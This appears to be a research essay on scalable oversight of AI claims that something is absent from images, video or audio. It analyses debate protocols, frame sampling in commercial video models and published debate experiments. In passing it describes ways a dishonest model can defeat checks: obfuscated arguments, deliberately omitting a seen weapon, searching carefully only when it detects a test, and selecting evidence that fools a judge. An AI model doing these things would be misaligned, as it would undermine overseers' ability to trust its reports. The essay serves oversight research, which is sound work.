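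Chen and colleagues run into the same obstacle while trying to avoid debate, which assumes that the two models have the right incentives and equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. They show that a verifier can rely on spot-checking a single model's answers, as long as changing a small share of them wouldn't change the conclusion. The number of checks grows as that share shrinks. For "no weapon present", changing one answer in 80 is enough to change the conclusion, so spot-checking saves no work.

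### When both sides know that a claim is false

An opponent may be sure that a claim is false without being able to say where it fails. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found this in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a few false steps that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater might say the same about a long, correct argument. They call this the *obfuscated argument* problem.

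Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration involves claims of absence. RSA-2048 is a very large number that mathematical tests show to be composite, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the opponent might have to find a factor to say which. The opponent's silence about either claim is therefore not evidence that the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can rely on the opponent's silence only when there is good reason to expect the opponent to find a flaw if one exists.

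Something similar could happen with a photograph. If everyone in the hall has their hands up, both models may conclude that somebody is holding a weapon but be unable to find the weapon in the image. Under the rules above, the opponent could point to the raised hands but not to a weapon, and the reporter would win.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the opponent can win even when nobody can find the flaw in an argument. It estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true, and the first model loses unless it can show that one of these estimates is wrong. This protects the judge against false claims, but an honest model can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

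The claim "No weapon present" isn't stable when it rests on 80 separate tiles. If the opponent gives each tile a 99% chance of being clear and treats the tiles as independent, the chance that all 80 are clear is only 45%. The protocol would tend to reject such claims even when they are true, so it gains soundness but loses completeness for the kind of claim the overseer wants to check.

### Opponents that can see the whole photograph

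The overseer may need only eight queries if the opponent already knows where the weapon is, but an opponent and overseer who learn about tiles only by asking need at least 72. Debate moves the search for the weapon from the overseer to the opponent.

For photographs, this may be a good trade. No one has the resources to find a factor of RSA-2048, but an opponent can search the hall by looking at 80 tiles, and the work grows only in proportion to the size of the image. The reporter has to do the same work to answer honestly, so the opponent doesn't need to be much more powerful than the reporter. The overseer, whose time is probably the scarcest, still opens only one tile.

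The opponent also doesn't have to ask the overseer about each tile. Li and colleagues' lower bound treats human judgement as a black box, so that nobody knows what a person would say about a tile without asking. A vision model that has learned to recognise pistols can often predict the answer. If it recognises the missed weapon with probability *s*, and otherwise names a random tile, its hit rate is

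h = s + (1 − s)/n

This is about 90% for any number of tiles when *s* = 90%, and 1/*n* when *s* = 0. An opponent that can narrow the search to five suspicious tiles but can't choose between them has a hit rate of at least 20% if the weapon is in one of them. The overseer could then let it name all five.

So an opponent escapes the bound to the extent that it can see what the reporter missed. Because this requires enough resolution, the opponent should scan full-size tiles before it passes.

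The opponent also needs different blind spots from the reporter's, as in a second search, because the weapons an honest reporter misses will mostly be difficult ones that a similar opponent may miss too. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger reporter might tell lies the opponent can't refute, and they suggest using the same network for both. That makes sense for arguments, but for absence claims it seems better to choose an opponent from a different family of models, or a specialised detector, even if it is somewhat less capable overall.

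So far, the opponent has the same limits as an independent second searcher, but its reward could give it an advantage. A second searcher learns to find weapons in general, including the easy ones the reporter would have reported anyway. An opponent earns points only for weapons the reporter left out, so training should direct it towards the reporter's particular weaknesses. Even with this reward, the opponent can't learn to find things it has no way of perceiving, and an overseer would have to measure whether the advantage is real.

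Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's activations. They argue this would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute. If the reporter had noticed the pistol and left it out, traces of it in the activations could lead the opponent to the right tile. The activations would be less useful if the reporter had never noticed the pistol.

Success could eventually make the opponent worse. Irving and colleagues worry that once both models have learned to be honest, they may lose the ability to point out lies, and one of them could then start lying again and win for a while. This might happen with absence claims if the reporter's "none" is always right, because every objection then fails and the opponent learns to accept the answer without checking. Irving and colleagues mention training against a pool of earlier opponents as a partial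 remedy.

An overseer can also keep testing the opponent with planted pistols, each sent with a false claim of "none". If the opponent found 190 of 200, its hit rate for weapons like the planted ones would be about 95%. The opponent mustn't be able to tell which claims are tests, or it could search carefully only during the tests.

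## Does the report cover the whole recording, or only the sampled frames?

An opponent can't point to an event in frames that it never received. The other proposals have the same limit, whether they rely on a trained reporter, a scan, a second searcher or a person rechecking a sample. It is fairly safe to assume that the material they examine covers the whole of a photograph, even if a service shrinks it, but it often covers only part of a video. A ten-minute video at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames, and many video models receive only a few dozen of them.

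If a model that sees only sampled frames reports that nobody entered the storeroom, the report's reliability depends on how far apart the frames were and how long a person would have been in view.

### The chance of catching a brief event

Suppose that software takes one frame every Δ seconds, and that an event lasts *d* seconds. The sample catches the event if at least one frame falls within those *d* seconds. If *d* is shorter than Δ, an event that starts between two frames reaches the next frame only if it starts in the last *d* seconds of the gap. If it is equally likely to start at any point in the gap, the chance of this is *d*/Δ. If *d* is at least Δ, the event can't fit between two frames. Therefore

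P(at least one frame shows the event) = min(1, d/Δ)

With 32 frames from a ten-minute recording, Δ is 600/32 = 18.75 seconds. A three-second event therefore has a 3/18.75, or 16%, chance of appearing in a sampled frame. Even a model that recognised the event in every frame showing it would miss it 84% of the time. If the overseer initially put the chance of such an event at 10%, the report "nothing happened" would lower it only to 8.5%.

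The formula assumes that the timing of the event is independent of the timing of the frames. An overseer can make this true by having trusted software choose the time of the first frame at random between 0 and Δ, and space the rest evenly. Choosing all 32 frames independently at random would be worse. The chance of catching the three-second event would fall slightly, to 15%, and a 30-second event would be missed 19% of the time, whereas evenly spaced frames always catch it.

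*d* is the time the evidence stays visible, which may be much longer or shorter than the event itself. Someone may need only three seconds to take a suitcase, but the empty space where it stood will appear in every later frame. The scoreboard in the football match worked the same way. But a person who spends ten minutes in the storeroom may be visible for only two seconds if the camera shows only the door.

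Some events also require more than one frame. A single picture of a hand on a suitcase doesn't show whether the person is picking it up or putting it down. If recognising an event takes at least *k* frames, the chance of getting enough of them is

min(1, max(0, d/Δ − k + 1))

For *k* = 2, an event no longer than Δ has no chance of appearing in two frames, and only an event of at least 2Δ is certain to.

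### A weaker claim that the overseer can check

The 32 frames of the storeroom can't support "nothing happened", but they can support a narrower statement. Every event longer than Δ includes at least one sampled frame, so the reporter could defend the claim "nobody was in view for longer than 18.75 seconds", provided that it would have recognised a person in any of the frames.

The overseer can check the first part of this without watching the recording, provided trusted software extracts the frames and records their timestamps. They only have to confirm that neighbouring frames are at most Δ apart and that the first and last frames are within Δ of the recording's start and end, much as they would check that tiles cover a photograph.

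The model must also recognise the event in the sampled frames. If it does so in a share *s* of the frames that show the event, the chance of finding an event of length *d*, shorter than the sampling interval Δ, is *s* · *d*/Δ. Taking more frames therefore helps only if the model can tell what they show. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that five video models usually left harmful content out of their summaries even when it was clearly visible to a person.

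Sampling also affects how much the overseer gains from the other proposals. If two independent searchers receive the same 32 frames, both miss at least 84% of three-second events, however different their blind spots are. Shifting the second searcher's frames by half an interval would double the chance that at least one sample includes a given event, to 32%. An opponent limited to the reporter's frames could at most find what the reporter overlooked in them, so the rules of a debate should let the opponent choose its own frames from the full recording.

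A statistical bound counts unsampled events as misses if someone made the answer key by watching the calibration recordings in full. But loosening the reporter's threshold can't recover an event that no sampled frame shows, just as it couldn't recover the fires for which Sandireddy's detector drew no box. The calibration recordings must also be as long as the new ones. In a one-minute clip, 32 frames are less than two seconds apart and always catch a three-second event, so a miss rate measured on such clips would be far too low for a ten-minute recording.

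### How current services sample video

The sampling interval varies widely between services, according to their developer documentation. *Video understanding*, Google's guide for Gemini developers, gives a default of one frame per second, with the frames placed in the model's context in a single pass. Google calls this mode *static*. Sampling at this rate catches every event that lasts at least one second and half of those that last half a second. The guide warns that it may miss details during rapid motion or quick scene changes.

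Amazon's Nova 2 Lite also takes one frame per second, but only for videos up to 16 minutes long. According to *Multimodal understanding*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, longer videos get a fixed total of 960 frames, spread further apart. For an hour of video, that is one frame every 3.75 seconds. An earlier AWS guide, *Prompting video understanding*, describes the same limit for older Nova models and says the model captures fewer details as a video gets longer. The table shows the chance that at least one frame falls within a three-second event.

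| Sampling | 10-minute video | 1-hour video | 3-hour video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 frames in total | 16% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| One frame per second, up to 960 frames (Nova 2 Lite) | 100% | 80% | 27% |
| One frame per second (Gemini, static mode) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AWS recommends keeping videos under an hour if they contain little motion and under 16 minutes if they contain a lot. The text of its page gives the limit as 960 frames, but a table on the same page lists 2,700 for a 45-minute video, which would be one per second. The chance of catching a one-second event in that video is 36% if the text is right and 100% if the table is. An overseer who relies on the service to choose the frames would have to test which is right.

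Nova also resizes every frame to 672 by 672 pixels, whatever its original shape. A pistol 80 pixels long, lying horizontally in a frame 3,840 pixels wide, would shrink to 14 pixels. An event can therefore appear in a sampled frame but be too small to recognise.

With other models, the developer chooses which frames to send. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists text and images as supported inputs and video and audio as unsupported, so a developer has to extract frames and send them as images. OpenAI's *Processing and narrating a video with GPT-4.1-mini's visual capabilities*, an older example for a smaller model, reads 618 frames from a video and notes that the model doesn't need all of them to understand what is going on. That is reasonable advice for narration, but a model can understand the gist of a video and still have no evidence about what happened between the frames it received.

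Having to extract the frames helps an overseer, because the extraction software can keep an exact list of the times it sampled, and the overseer doesn't have to guess how a service works.

### Sampling more densely

A remedy is to sample more frames. To catch every event that lasts at least *d* seconds, the frames must be no more than *d* seconds apart, so a recording of *L* seconds needs about *L*/*d* frames. A 12-hour overnight recording of the storeroom needs 21,600 frames to catch anyone who is in view for two seconds.

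In Gemini's static mode, a frame takes 66 tokens at low resolution and 258 otherwise. Sampling five frames per second would catch every event lasting at least a fifth of a second, but for a three-hour recording the low-resolution frames alone would take about 3.6 million tokens. Google's stated limit for a model with a 1-million-token context is three hours at one frame per second. A developer would therefore have to cut the recording into clips and send them separately. Static mode allows this by letting the caller set the frame rate and the start and end of each clip. The procedure is the same as cutting a photograph into tiles, with similar overhead and a similar record at the end.

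False alarms add up here too. If a model wrongly reports a person in one of every 1,000 frames of an empty doorway, the overseer would have to dismiss about 22 false alarms across the 21,600 frames.

### Choosing frames by their relevance to the question

Most of a long recording is usually irrelevant to the question, so a model can save a lot of work by looking only at the promising parts. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a system of this kind, which Google launched in September 2026 as an alternative to static mode. The model decides which parts of a video to load, at what frame rate, and whether to load frames, sound or a transcript. It can return to an interesting stretch and sample it more densely, which may reveal changes that take only a fraction of a second.

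Doshi and Lučić of Google DeepMind report that on standard video benchmarks the new mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens and raises accuracy by up to 7%. This suggests that the model can often find what it needs while loading much less, but the benchmarks don't measure how often it fails to load the only moment that would have disproved a claim that something is absent.

A model can easily leave out such a moment. If it uses 88% fewer tokens than static mode, it can't have loaded all the same frames and sound at the same resolution. Suppose it loads a tenth of a three-hour recording, or 54 of its 540 clips of 20 seconds each. Let *g* be the probability that it loads the right clip when the event is somewhere in the recording, and *s* the probability that it then recognises the event. It finds the event with probability *g* · *s*.

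If the reporter says that a van stopped at the gate, and supplies the clip, the overseer can watch it. The value of *g* no longer matters, because the search has succeeded. If the reporter says that no van stopped, everything depends on *g*. With *s* at 95% and an initial chance of 10%, the answer "none" lowers the chance of a van to 1.6% if *g* is 90%, but only to 5.5% if *g* is 50%. (These figures ignore false alarms.)

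A guided search may still be better than evenly spaced frames for absence claims when the overseer can allow only a few looks. Loading 54 clips at random would make *g* 10%, and a model that searches where vans tend to stop should do better. But the overseer can't work out *g* from the report, and it is probably lowest for events that happen at unexpected times or leave no trace in whatever the model consulted first. If the model starts with the transcript to check whether anybody took a laptop, it will find no hint of a theft that nobody mentioned.

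Google's developer guide recommends the new mode for long videos and for questions about specific moments, and static mode "when every frame matters". According to the guide, developers can confirm that the new mode was active by checking the response, which contains an entry for each time the model requested a piece of the video or a transcript. In the guide's example, these entries have identifiers and signatures but no start or end times, so an overseer could tell that the model had loaded something, but not which parts of the recording it had skipped.

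Some ways of skipping frames avoid this problem. If a fixed camera films a storeroom door, trusted software can compare every frame with the previous one and pass on only those in which something has changed. A person can't walk through the door without changing the picture, so with a sensitive enough setting the software would skip only frames in which nothing moved. The software examines the whole recording, though in a simple way, and testers can easily measure its errors by walking through the door. This method doesn't work for a moving camera or a crowded hall, because almost every frame differs from the one before.

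### Models that return a time for events that never happened

Better coverage is little use if the model can't answer "none". In *video moment retrieval*, a model receives a video and a sentence, and points to the moment the sentence describes by returning its start and end times. *Moment of Untruth* (Flanagan, Damen and Wray, 2025) shows that standard models for this task return times even when the moment isn't in the video, such as when the video shows someone eating dinner and the sentence describes a gazelle leaping over shrubs. The three models tested, UniVTG, CG-DETR and QD-DETR, rejected 0% of the sentences about events that weren't in the video, because they were designed on the assumption that the event always occurs.

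Flanagan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of *negative query*, a sentence about something that doesn't happen in the video:

- An *in-domain* negative describes something that could plausibly have happened there, such as "the person opens the oven" for a kitchen video in which nobody does.
- An *out-of-domain* negative comes from an entirely different setting, such as a player hitting a ball across a net.

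The in-domain negatives came from other videos in the same dataset, and language models wrote the out-of-domain ones, on subjects such as animal behaviour and competitive sports.

The models already compute two scores for each part of a video. The *indicator score* estimates how likely that part is to match the sentence, and the *saliency score* measures how relevant it is for picking out highlights. Flanagan and colleagues first tried rejecting a sentence whenever its score was lower than that of almost every genuine sentence in the training data. On QVHighlights, a collection of vlogs and news reports, this method rejected less than 10% of the negatives with the indicator score and 65% to 90% with the saliency score. On Charades-STA, a collection of scripted home videos, it rejected only 6% to 23% with the saliency score. So the models sometimes computed useful information about whether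 the event was there, but didn't use it when they returned a time.

The remedy was an added classifier that sums the two scores for each part of the video, passes the sequence through a small recurrent network, and returns one number for whether the event occurs. The recurrent network can handle videos of any length. During training, the target for both scores is zero on negative queries, and the model gets no start or end time to learn. The table shows the effect on UniVTG. A moment counts as correctly located if the predicted and true spans overlap for at least half of the total time they cover together.

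| | QVHighlights, original | QVHighlights, with classifier | Charades-STA, original | Charades-STA, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moments correctly located | 67.4% | 63.5% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| In-domain negatives rejected | 0% | 96.8% | 0% | 64.1% |
| Out-of-domain negatives rejected | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The abstract gives an average rejection rate of 98.4%, with retrieval within 3.87% of the original. Both figures match the results on QVHighlights alone, where retrieval fell by 3.87 percentage points. On Charades-STA, retrieval fell by 4.7 points, and the model accepted more than a third of the plausible sentences about events that didn't occur. Flanagan and colleagues think this is because similar actions occur in many of the Charades-STA videos.

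Perfect rejection of unrelated sentences is weak evidence that a model's absence claims are reliable. A model can reject a sentence about tennis after seeing one frame of a kitchen from anywhere in the recording, but to reject "the person opens the oven", it has to rule out every moment at which the oven might have opened. When Flanagan and colleagues trained the classifier with out-of-domain negatives only, it still rejected all the unrelated sentences on QVHighlights but only about 33% of the plausible ones.

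Even the in-domain test is easier than many of the questions an overseer would ask. To avoid pairing a sentence with a video of the event it describes, Flanagan and colleagues used only videos from the less similar half of the dataset. That was sensible because it reduced errors in the answer key, but it also removed many of the cases where the video nearly matches the sentence. When an overseer asks whether anyone opened the storeroom door, the recording will show that door, and probably people near it.

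The overseer also needs to know how often the classifier rejects an event that did happen, since this produces a false "none". Flanagan and colleagues attribute most of the loss in retrieval to this error. If it explains the entire loss, the classifier wrongly rejected about 6% of the moments the original model could locate on QVHighlights and about 8% on Charades-STA. The rate could well be higher for moments the original model couldn't locate, which are presumably harder to recognise.

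### Absence claims about sound

For claims about sound, the overseer first has to find out whether the model received any audio. AWS notes that Nova models don't process a video's audio track, so a Nova report that nobody mentioned a price would be worthless unless a spoken price would also have appeared on screen. Vercel's developer guide *Video input* points out that sending selected frames to an image-only model loses the sound too.

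When a model receives the audio, it often receives all of it. Gemini's static mode represents each second of sound as 32 tokens, with no gaps like those between sampled video frames. A one-second alarm that falls between two frames is still in the audio. In this respect, audio supports claims of absence better than video does, though compression can lose a faint sound, just as shrinking a picture can lose a small object.

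A report based on a transcript may also miss parts of the recording. Transcription software often uses a speech detector to skip stretches without speech, which saves computation and prevents the software from inventing words during silence. But if the detector passes 90% of whispered remarks and the transcriber gets 95% of those right, the transcript correctly records about 86% of all the whispered remarks. The transcript can't support a claim such as "no glass broke", because the detector is supposed to skip that sound.

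An overseer can check skipped audio more easily than skipped video. The gaps between sampled video frames make up nearly the whole recording, but in a three-hour call the detector might skip only 20 minutes, and the software can record which stretches those were. Someone could listen to all of them, or a model that recognises other sounds could process them. Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API*, an older guide, mentions birdsong and sirens as sounds that Gemini can understand.

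**Overlapping sounds** are harder to deal with, because no part of the recording is missing. A coat in front of a pistol hides it in a photograph, but sounds that occur together add up, so a quiet remark under loud music is still in the recording but may be impossible to make out. Splitting the recording into shorter clips doesn't separate them. Some recordings keep speakers apart, such as telephone calls with each side on its own channel, but according to the same guide, Gemini merges several channels into one. If two people talk at once, an overseer should have the software send each channel separately.

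Measuring the miss rate with planted items is easier in audio than in images because sounds add together. Trusted software can add a recorded phrase to a call by summing the two signals, at several levels of loudness, and count how often the reporter finds it. The phrase has no visible edge, as a pistol pasted into an image might, but the software would have to imitate the room's echo and the telephone line's distortion. The results should give a separate miss rate for each loudness level, since a good average could hide a complete failure on quiet speech.

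An audio model may also report sounds that are absent, as some image models did with absent objects. A model given both picture and sound might report barking because the picture shows a dog. The overseer can listen at the timestamp and dismiss the report, so the direct result is a false alarm. But if the model answers "yes" equally often whether or not the sound is there, its "no" also gives no information about whether the sound is there.

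Trusted software can detect such a model by replacing the audio track with silence and repeating the questions. If the model still reports barking, its answers about barking come from the picture.

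## Do opponents in image debates improve the judge's verdict?

When a reporter has wrongly answered "none", two things have to go right before the overseer rejects the claim. The opponent has to name a tile that shows the weapon, which it does with probability *h* (its hit rate), and the overseer has to recognise the weapon in that tile. If *v* is the probability of the second step, the share of false claims that the overseer catches is

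h · v

The theory assumes that the hit rate and the overseer's recognition rate are both close to 1. If each is 95%, the overseer catches about 90% of false claims. If the hit rate is 60% and the overseer recognises 80% of weapons, the overseer catches only 48%.

Most experiments on debates about images let the judge see the image, so they can't help estimate these numbers for an overseer who lacks it. In *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026), the judge is instructed to read the image and use the debate only as auxiliary evidence. The judge in *iMAD* (2025) also receives the image. Three studies kept the image from the judge, and their results differ on how much an opponent helps.

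### Digits, cats and dogs

The oldest is the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues. Its judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from only 4 or 6 white pixels, chosen at random. In the debate, an honest player named the right digit and a liar named a wrong one. They took turns revealing one white pixel at a time, and the judge then chose between the two digits.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar doesn't commit | Honest player wins, liar commits in advance |
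|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the version without commitment, the judge considered all ten digits, and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar.

The last column is a harder test than it looks, because the liar tried all nine wrong digits for each image and won if any of them fooled the judge. Commitment helps so much because the honest player could choose different pixels against each lie. Against a liar who has committed to "3", the honest player needs only pixels that don't fit a 3. Without a commitment, the liar can wait to see which wrong digit the judge leans towards, so the same few pixels have to rule out all nine. "No weapon present" is a commitment of this kind, since the reporter can't change it after the opponent has named a tile.

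The experiment shows that well-chosen pixels can lead a weak judge to the truth even when a liar chooses half of them. It doesn't measure an opponent's ability to find anything. Irving and colleagues told the honest player the right digit, and both players were search algorithms that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge's own network to evaluate the results.

Players couldn't reveal black pixels, and the lies that succeeded were mostly about 8s and 9s. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge's errors were spread fairly widely over the digits. Debate therefore seems to have corrected most errors except those where the truth depended on a missing stroke. Repeating the experiment with black pixels allowed would show whether the rule caused the remaining errors.

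Irving and colleagues also played a game with people as the two debaters and the judge. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge, who can't see the photograph. In their example, Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob replies that the animal is a dog playing in grass and that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that if it were grass, the top or bottom of a thin rectangle she has drawn would also be green. If Bob insists that one of those ends is green, she can reveal a pixel there.

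Here a pixel can show that something is missing, which the digit players could not do. If Bob's story is true, a particular place should be green, so a pixel from that place can show that the green is missing. "No weapon present" is a claim about every place in the image.

Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult when the players knew how to play, and that the honest player usually won. They played only informally, gave no win rates, and left a formal experiment to others. A cat that fills much of a photograph is also easy for both debaters to see.

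### When the control is a single model that picks the evidence

Comparing debate with random pixels doesn't show whether the opponent helped, because a single model that chooses good pixels might do as well. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, repeats the digit experiment with a single model as the control. In this setup, called *consultancy*, the model (the consultant) names a class and selects all the evidence for it, with no opponent to contradict it.

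The study uses three datasets of small images, showing digits, clothing (FashionMNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Each dataset has an original version and a "whitened" version, which removes the simple statistical differences between classes. The study divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four. In consultancy, the consultant picks all four. In debate, the first player names a class, then that player and an opponent pick two cells each. The opponent tries to make the judge less confident in the first player's class.

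The players are again search algorithms that can query the judge, and they vary in how hard they optimise. At full strength, a player takes its best option. At lower strengths, it picks at random from its best few options, and at the lowest, from all of them. Such a player is called a *quantilizer*. The table shows how often the first player named the right class when the judge had learned from random cells and didn't change afterwards. In the debate column, the players take turns revealing one cell at a time.

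| Images | Consultancy, weakest | Consultancy, strongest | Debate, strongest | Classifier that sees the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

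A stronger consultant is less honest, because it finds rare sets of cells that make the judge confident in a wrong class. Debate prevents most of this. At full strength, debate beats consultancy by 5 to 23 percentage points. But at its best strength, its margin over the weakest consultancy is at most 2.9 points, and below one point on four of the six collections.

The weakest consultancy does so well because it names the class in which the judge is most confident on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. Its choice therefore draws on the whole image, although the judge sees only four cells at a time. The post concludes that the opponent mainly limits the first player's optimisation, keeping it away from sets of cells that fool the judge, which is a smaller benefit than debate should have in theory.

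The second part of the study trains the judge on the games so that it can learn how players select evidence. This mostly removes debate's advantage. When the judge also sees which class the first player named, its accuracy on digits is 94.4% with consultancy and 93.3% to 94.1%, depending on the scoring rule, with debates in which each player reveals both its cells at once. On whitened clothing, the figures are 75.5% for consultancy and 75.3% to 76.1% for these debates. When debaters take turns revealing one cell at a time, accuracy falls to about 88% to 89% on digits and 65% to 68% on clothing. The post gives no clear explanation for this drop.

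A further control shuffled the four cells so the judge couldn't tell which player had revealed each one. This made little difference when the judge could see the first player's claim. The judge had learned mostly to believe the claim, but to score it lower when the revealed cells showed it was false. The first player searched for the class that the judge would score highest, so it usually had a reason to name the right one.

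The scoring rule affected the judge's accuracy. In one version, the opponent also had to name a class at the start, and it often named the same one as the first player. Neither player then gained anything by revealing useful cells. A judge that didn't see the claims was right only about 58% of the time on digits, slightly worse than a judge shown random cells. The post recommends letting the opponent name its class only after all the cells are open. An opponent that agrees with "no weapon present" before searching would be similarly useless, so the rules should give it a reason to search first.

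### Why a hidden pistol is a different problem

These results count against the idea that an opponent always helps, but the task differs from the hall in two ways that matter.

Almost any four cells of a 7 give some evidence of whether it is a 7, so averaging over many random sets works well. But if a pistol is visible in one of 80 tiles, only 5% of the possible sets of four tiles include it, so the average over all sets would hardly differ between the hall with the pistol and the hall without it. The post warns that its result probably depends on random evidence being informative, and gives the example of random lines from a book, which would rarely help to answer a specific question.

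Consultancy also has no chance in the hall. The best cells for a false class usually look at least a little different from the best cells for a true one, so a trained judge can learn to tell them apart. The best tile for "no weapon present" is bare floor in both cases. Suppose that half the photographs contain a pistol, visible in one tile, and that the reporter always answers "none". The overseer opens one tile and rejects the claim only if it shows a pistol:

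- If the reporter chooses the tile, the overseer is right 50% of the time.
- If chance chooses the tile, the overseer is right 50.6% of the time.
- If an opponent with a hit rate of 90% chooses the tile, the overseer is right 95% of the time, provided that they recognise every pistol.

So an opponent could help far more with absence claims than with digits. Whether it does depends on the hit rate, which neither experiment measured because the search algorithms had complete information about every image.

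### A judge that reads descriptions

Adhikari and Lapata used debaters that had to interpret the images themselves: four vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used three sets of questions about images: MME, which has yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning; MMMU, which requires college-level knowledge; and MathVista, which covers mathematics. The judge was a language model with 32 billion parameters that couldn't take images as input.

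Two models debated a question only if they had given different answers. Each defended its own, so neither had to argue for something it didn't believe. After two rounds, the judge read the arguments together with a description of the image from each debater. It was told to list each side's premises, rate them for relevance, plausibility and detail, and check that they agreed with that side's description. In consultancy, one model defended its answer against the judge's questions.

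The table shows accuracy on the questions where the models disagreed, averaged over each model's opponents.

| Model | Alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

(These figures are from the preprint. The published version is called *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*.)

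Debate beats consultancy in every row. Picking one of the two answers at random would be right about 42% of the time, so a judge that never saw the images gained about 17 points from the descriptions and arguments. But always believing the best model, Qwen2.5-VL, would have worked nearly as well, since it was right in 55.0% of its disagreements. When one debater was much weaker than the other, as with Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME, both debate and consultancy made the answers worse.

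Part of the gain may also come from the judge's own reasoning. The judge was over four times as large as the debaters, and on multiple-choice questions it could reject both their answers. Testing a judge that read only the two descriptions, without the arguments, would be a useful further control.

Models in debates won roughly as often as they were right. In consultancy, where the judge hears no opponent, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right. A false description seems to be less persuasive when an opponent can contradict it.

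But this judge can't open a crop of the image. It can notice when a debater contradicts itself, but not when a consistent description is false, and Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model can mislead it with an invented description. They suggest that future work give the judge partial access to the image, which an overseer would have by opening the disputed tile.

### What both models miss is never debated

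A debate that starts only when two models disagree can't correct a mistake they share. If both overlook a pistol in a photograph, both answer that there is none, and the judge never reviews the photograph.

Adhikari and Lapata's figures allow a rough estimate of how often two models make the same mistake. On MME's 2,374 questions, the four models were wrong 25% of the time on average. The six possible pairs produced 4,058 debates, so the average pair disagreed on about 28% of the questions. Two models disagree on a yes-or-no question when exactly one of them is wrong, so both were wrong on about 11% of the questions, compared with 6% if their errors had been independent. More than two fifths of a typical model's mistakes therefore never reached the judge.

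Suppose two models each miss 10% of the weapons in a set of photographs, and 5.8% are missed by both, as Bugaud's correlation for models from different families suggested. The models then disagree about the 8.4% that only one of them misses. A perfect judge would settle all of these disagreements correctly, reducing the miss rate from 10% to 5.8%. A judge that is right about 60% of the time, as in the table above, would reduce it only to 9.2%.

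Letting the judge see the disputed crop should bring the result close to 5.8%. To get below that, at least one model has to find something it missed the first time. This is an argument for rules like "name a tile or pass", which make the opponent search every photograph even if its first answer was also "none". The reward gives it a reason to re-examine each tile at full size. None of the three studies shows how many more items a model would find this way.

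### Judges that check and judges that summarise

The other factor, *v*, depends on what the judge does with the opponent's claim. The best recent evidence comes from tasks without photographs.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming problems and grid puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, another instance of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and had no measurable effect for the other two. (The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.)

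In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said. In one of those two pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule.

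An overseer of the hall photograph would easily meet the first condition, because almost any opponent with the photograph knows more about it than someone without it. The second depends on the rules. If they require the overseer to open the named tile and decide by what it shows, there is little to summarise. The study also found that the critic's first statement produced nearly all of the benefit. For the successful pairs, verdicts with and without later rebuttals agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. This supports a debate that consists of naming one tile, though rebuttals could still matter when a tile is ambiguous.

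People may be better judges of debates than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop may also be chance. These models started out much more accurate than the people, so they had less to gain.

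These judges had to decide which of two arguments was more convincing, whereas the overseer only has to recognise a pistol in a crop. Naming a tile makes the point of disagreement about as exact as it can be, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* gives some reason to think that narrowing a dispute helps. In that paper, models worked together to find the exact point on which they disagreed, instead of defending fixed positions. Non-expert model judges were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

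### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies tests a claim that something is absent from a large image, where a single small item would make the claim false. Such an experiment seems feasible with existing models.

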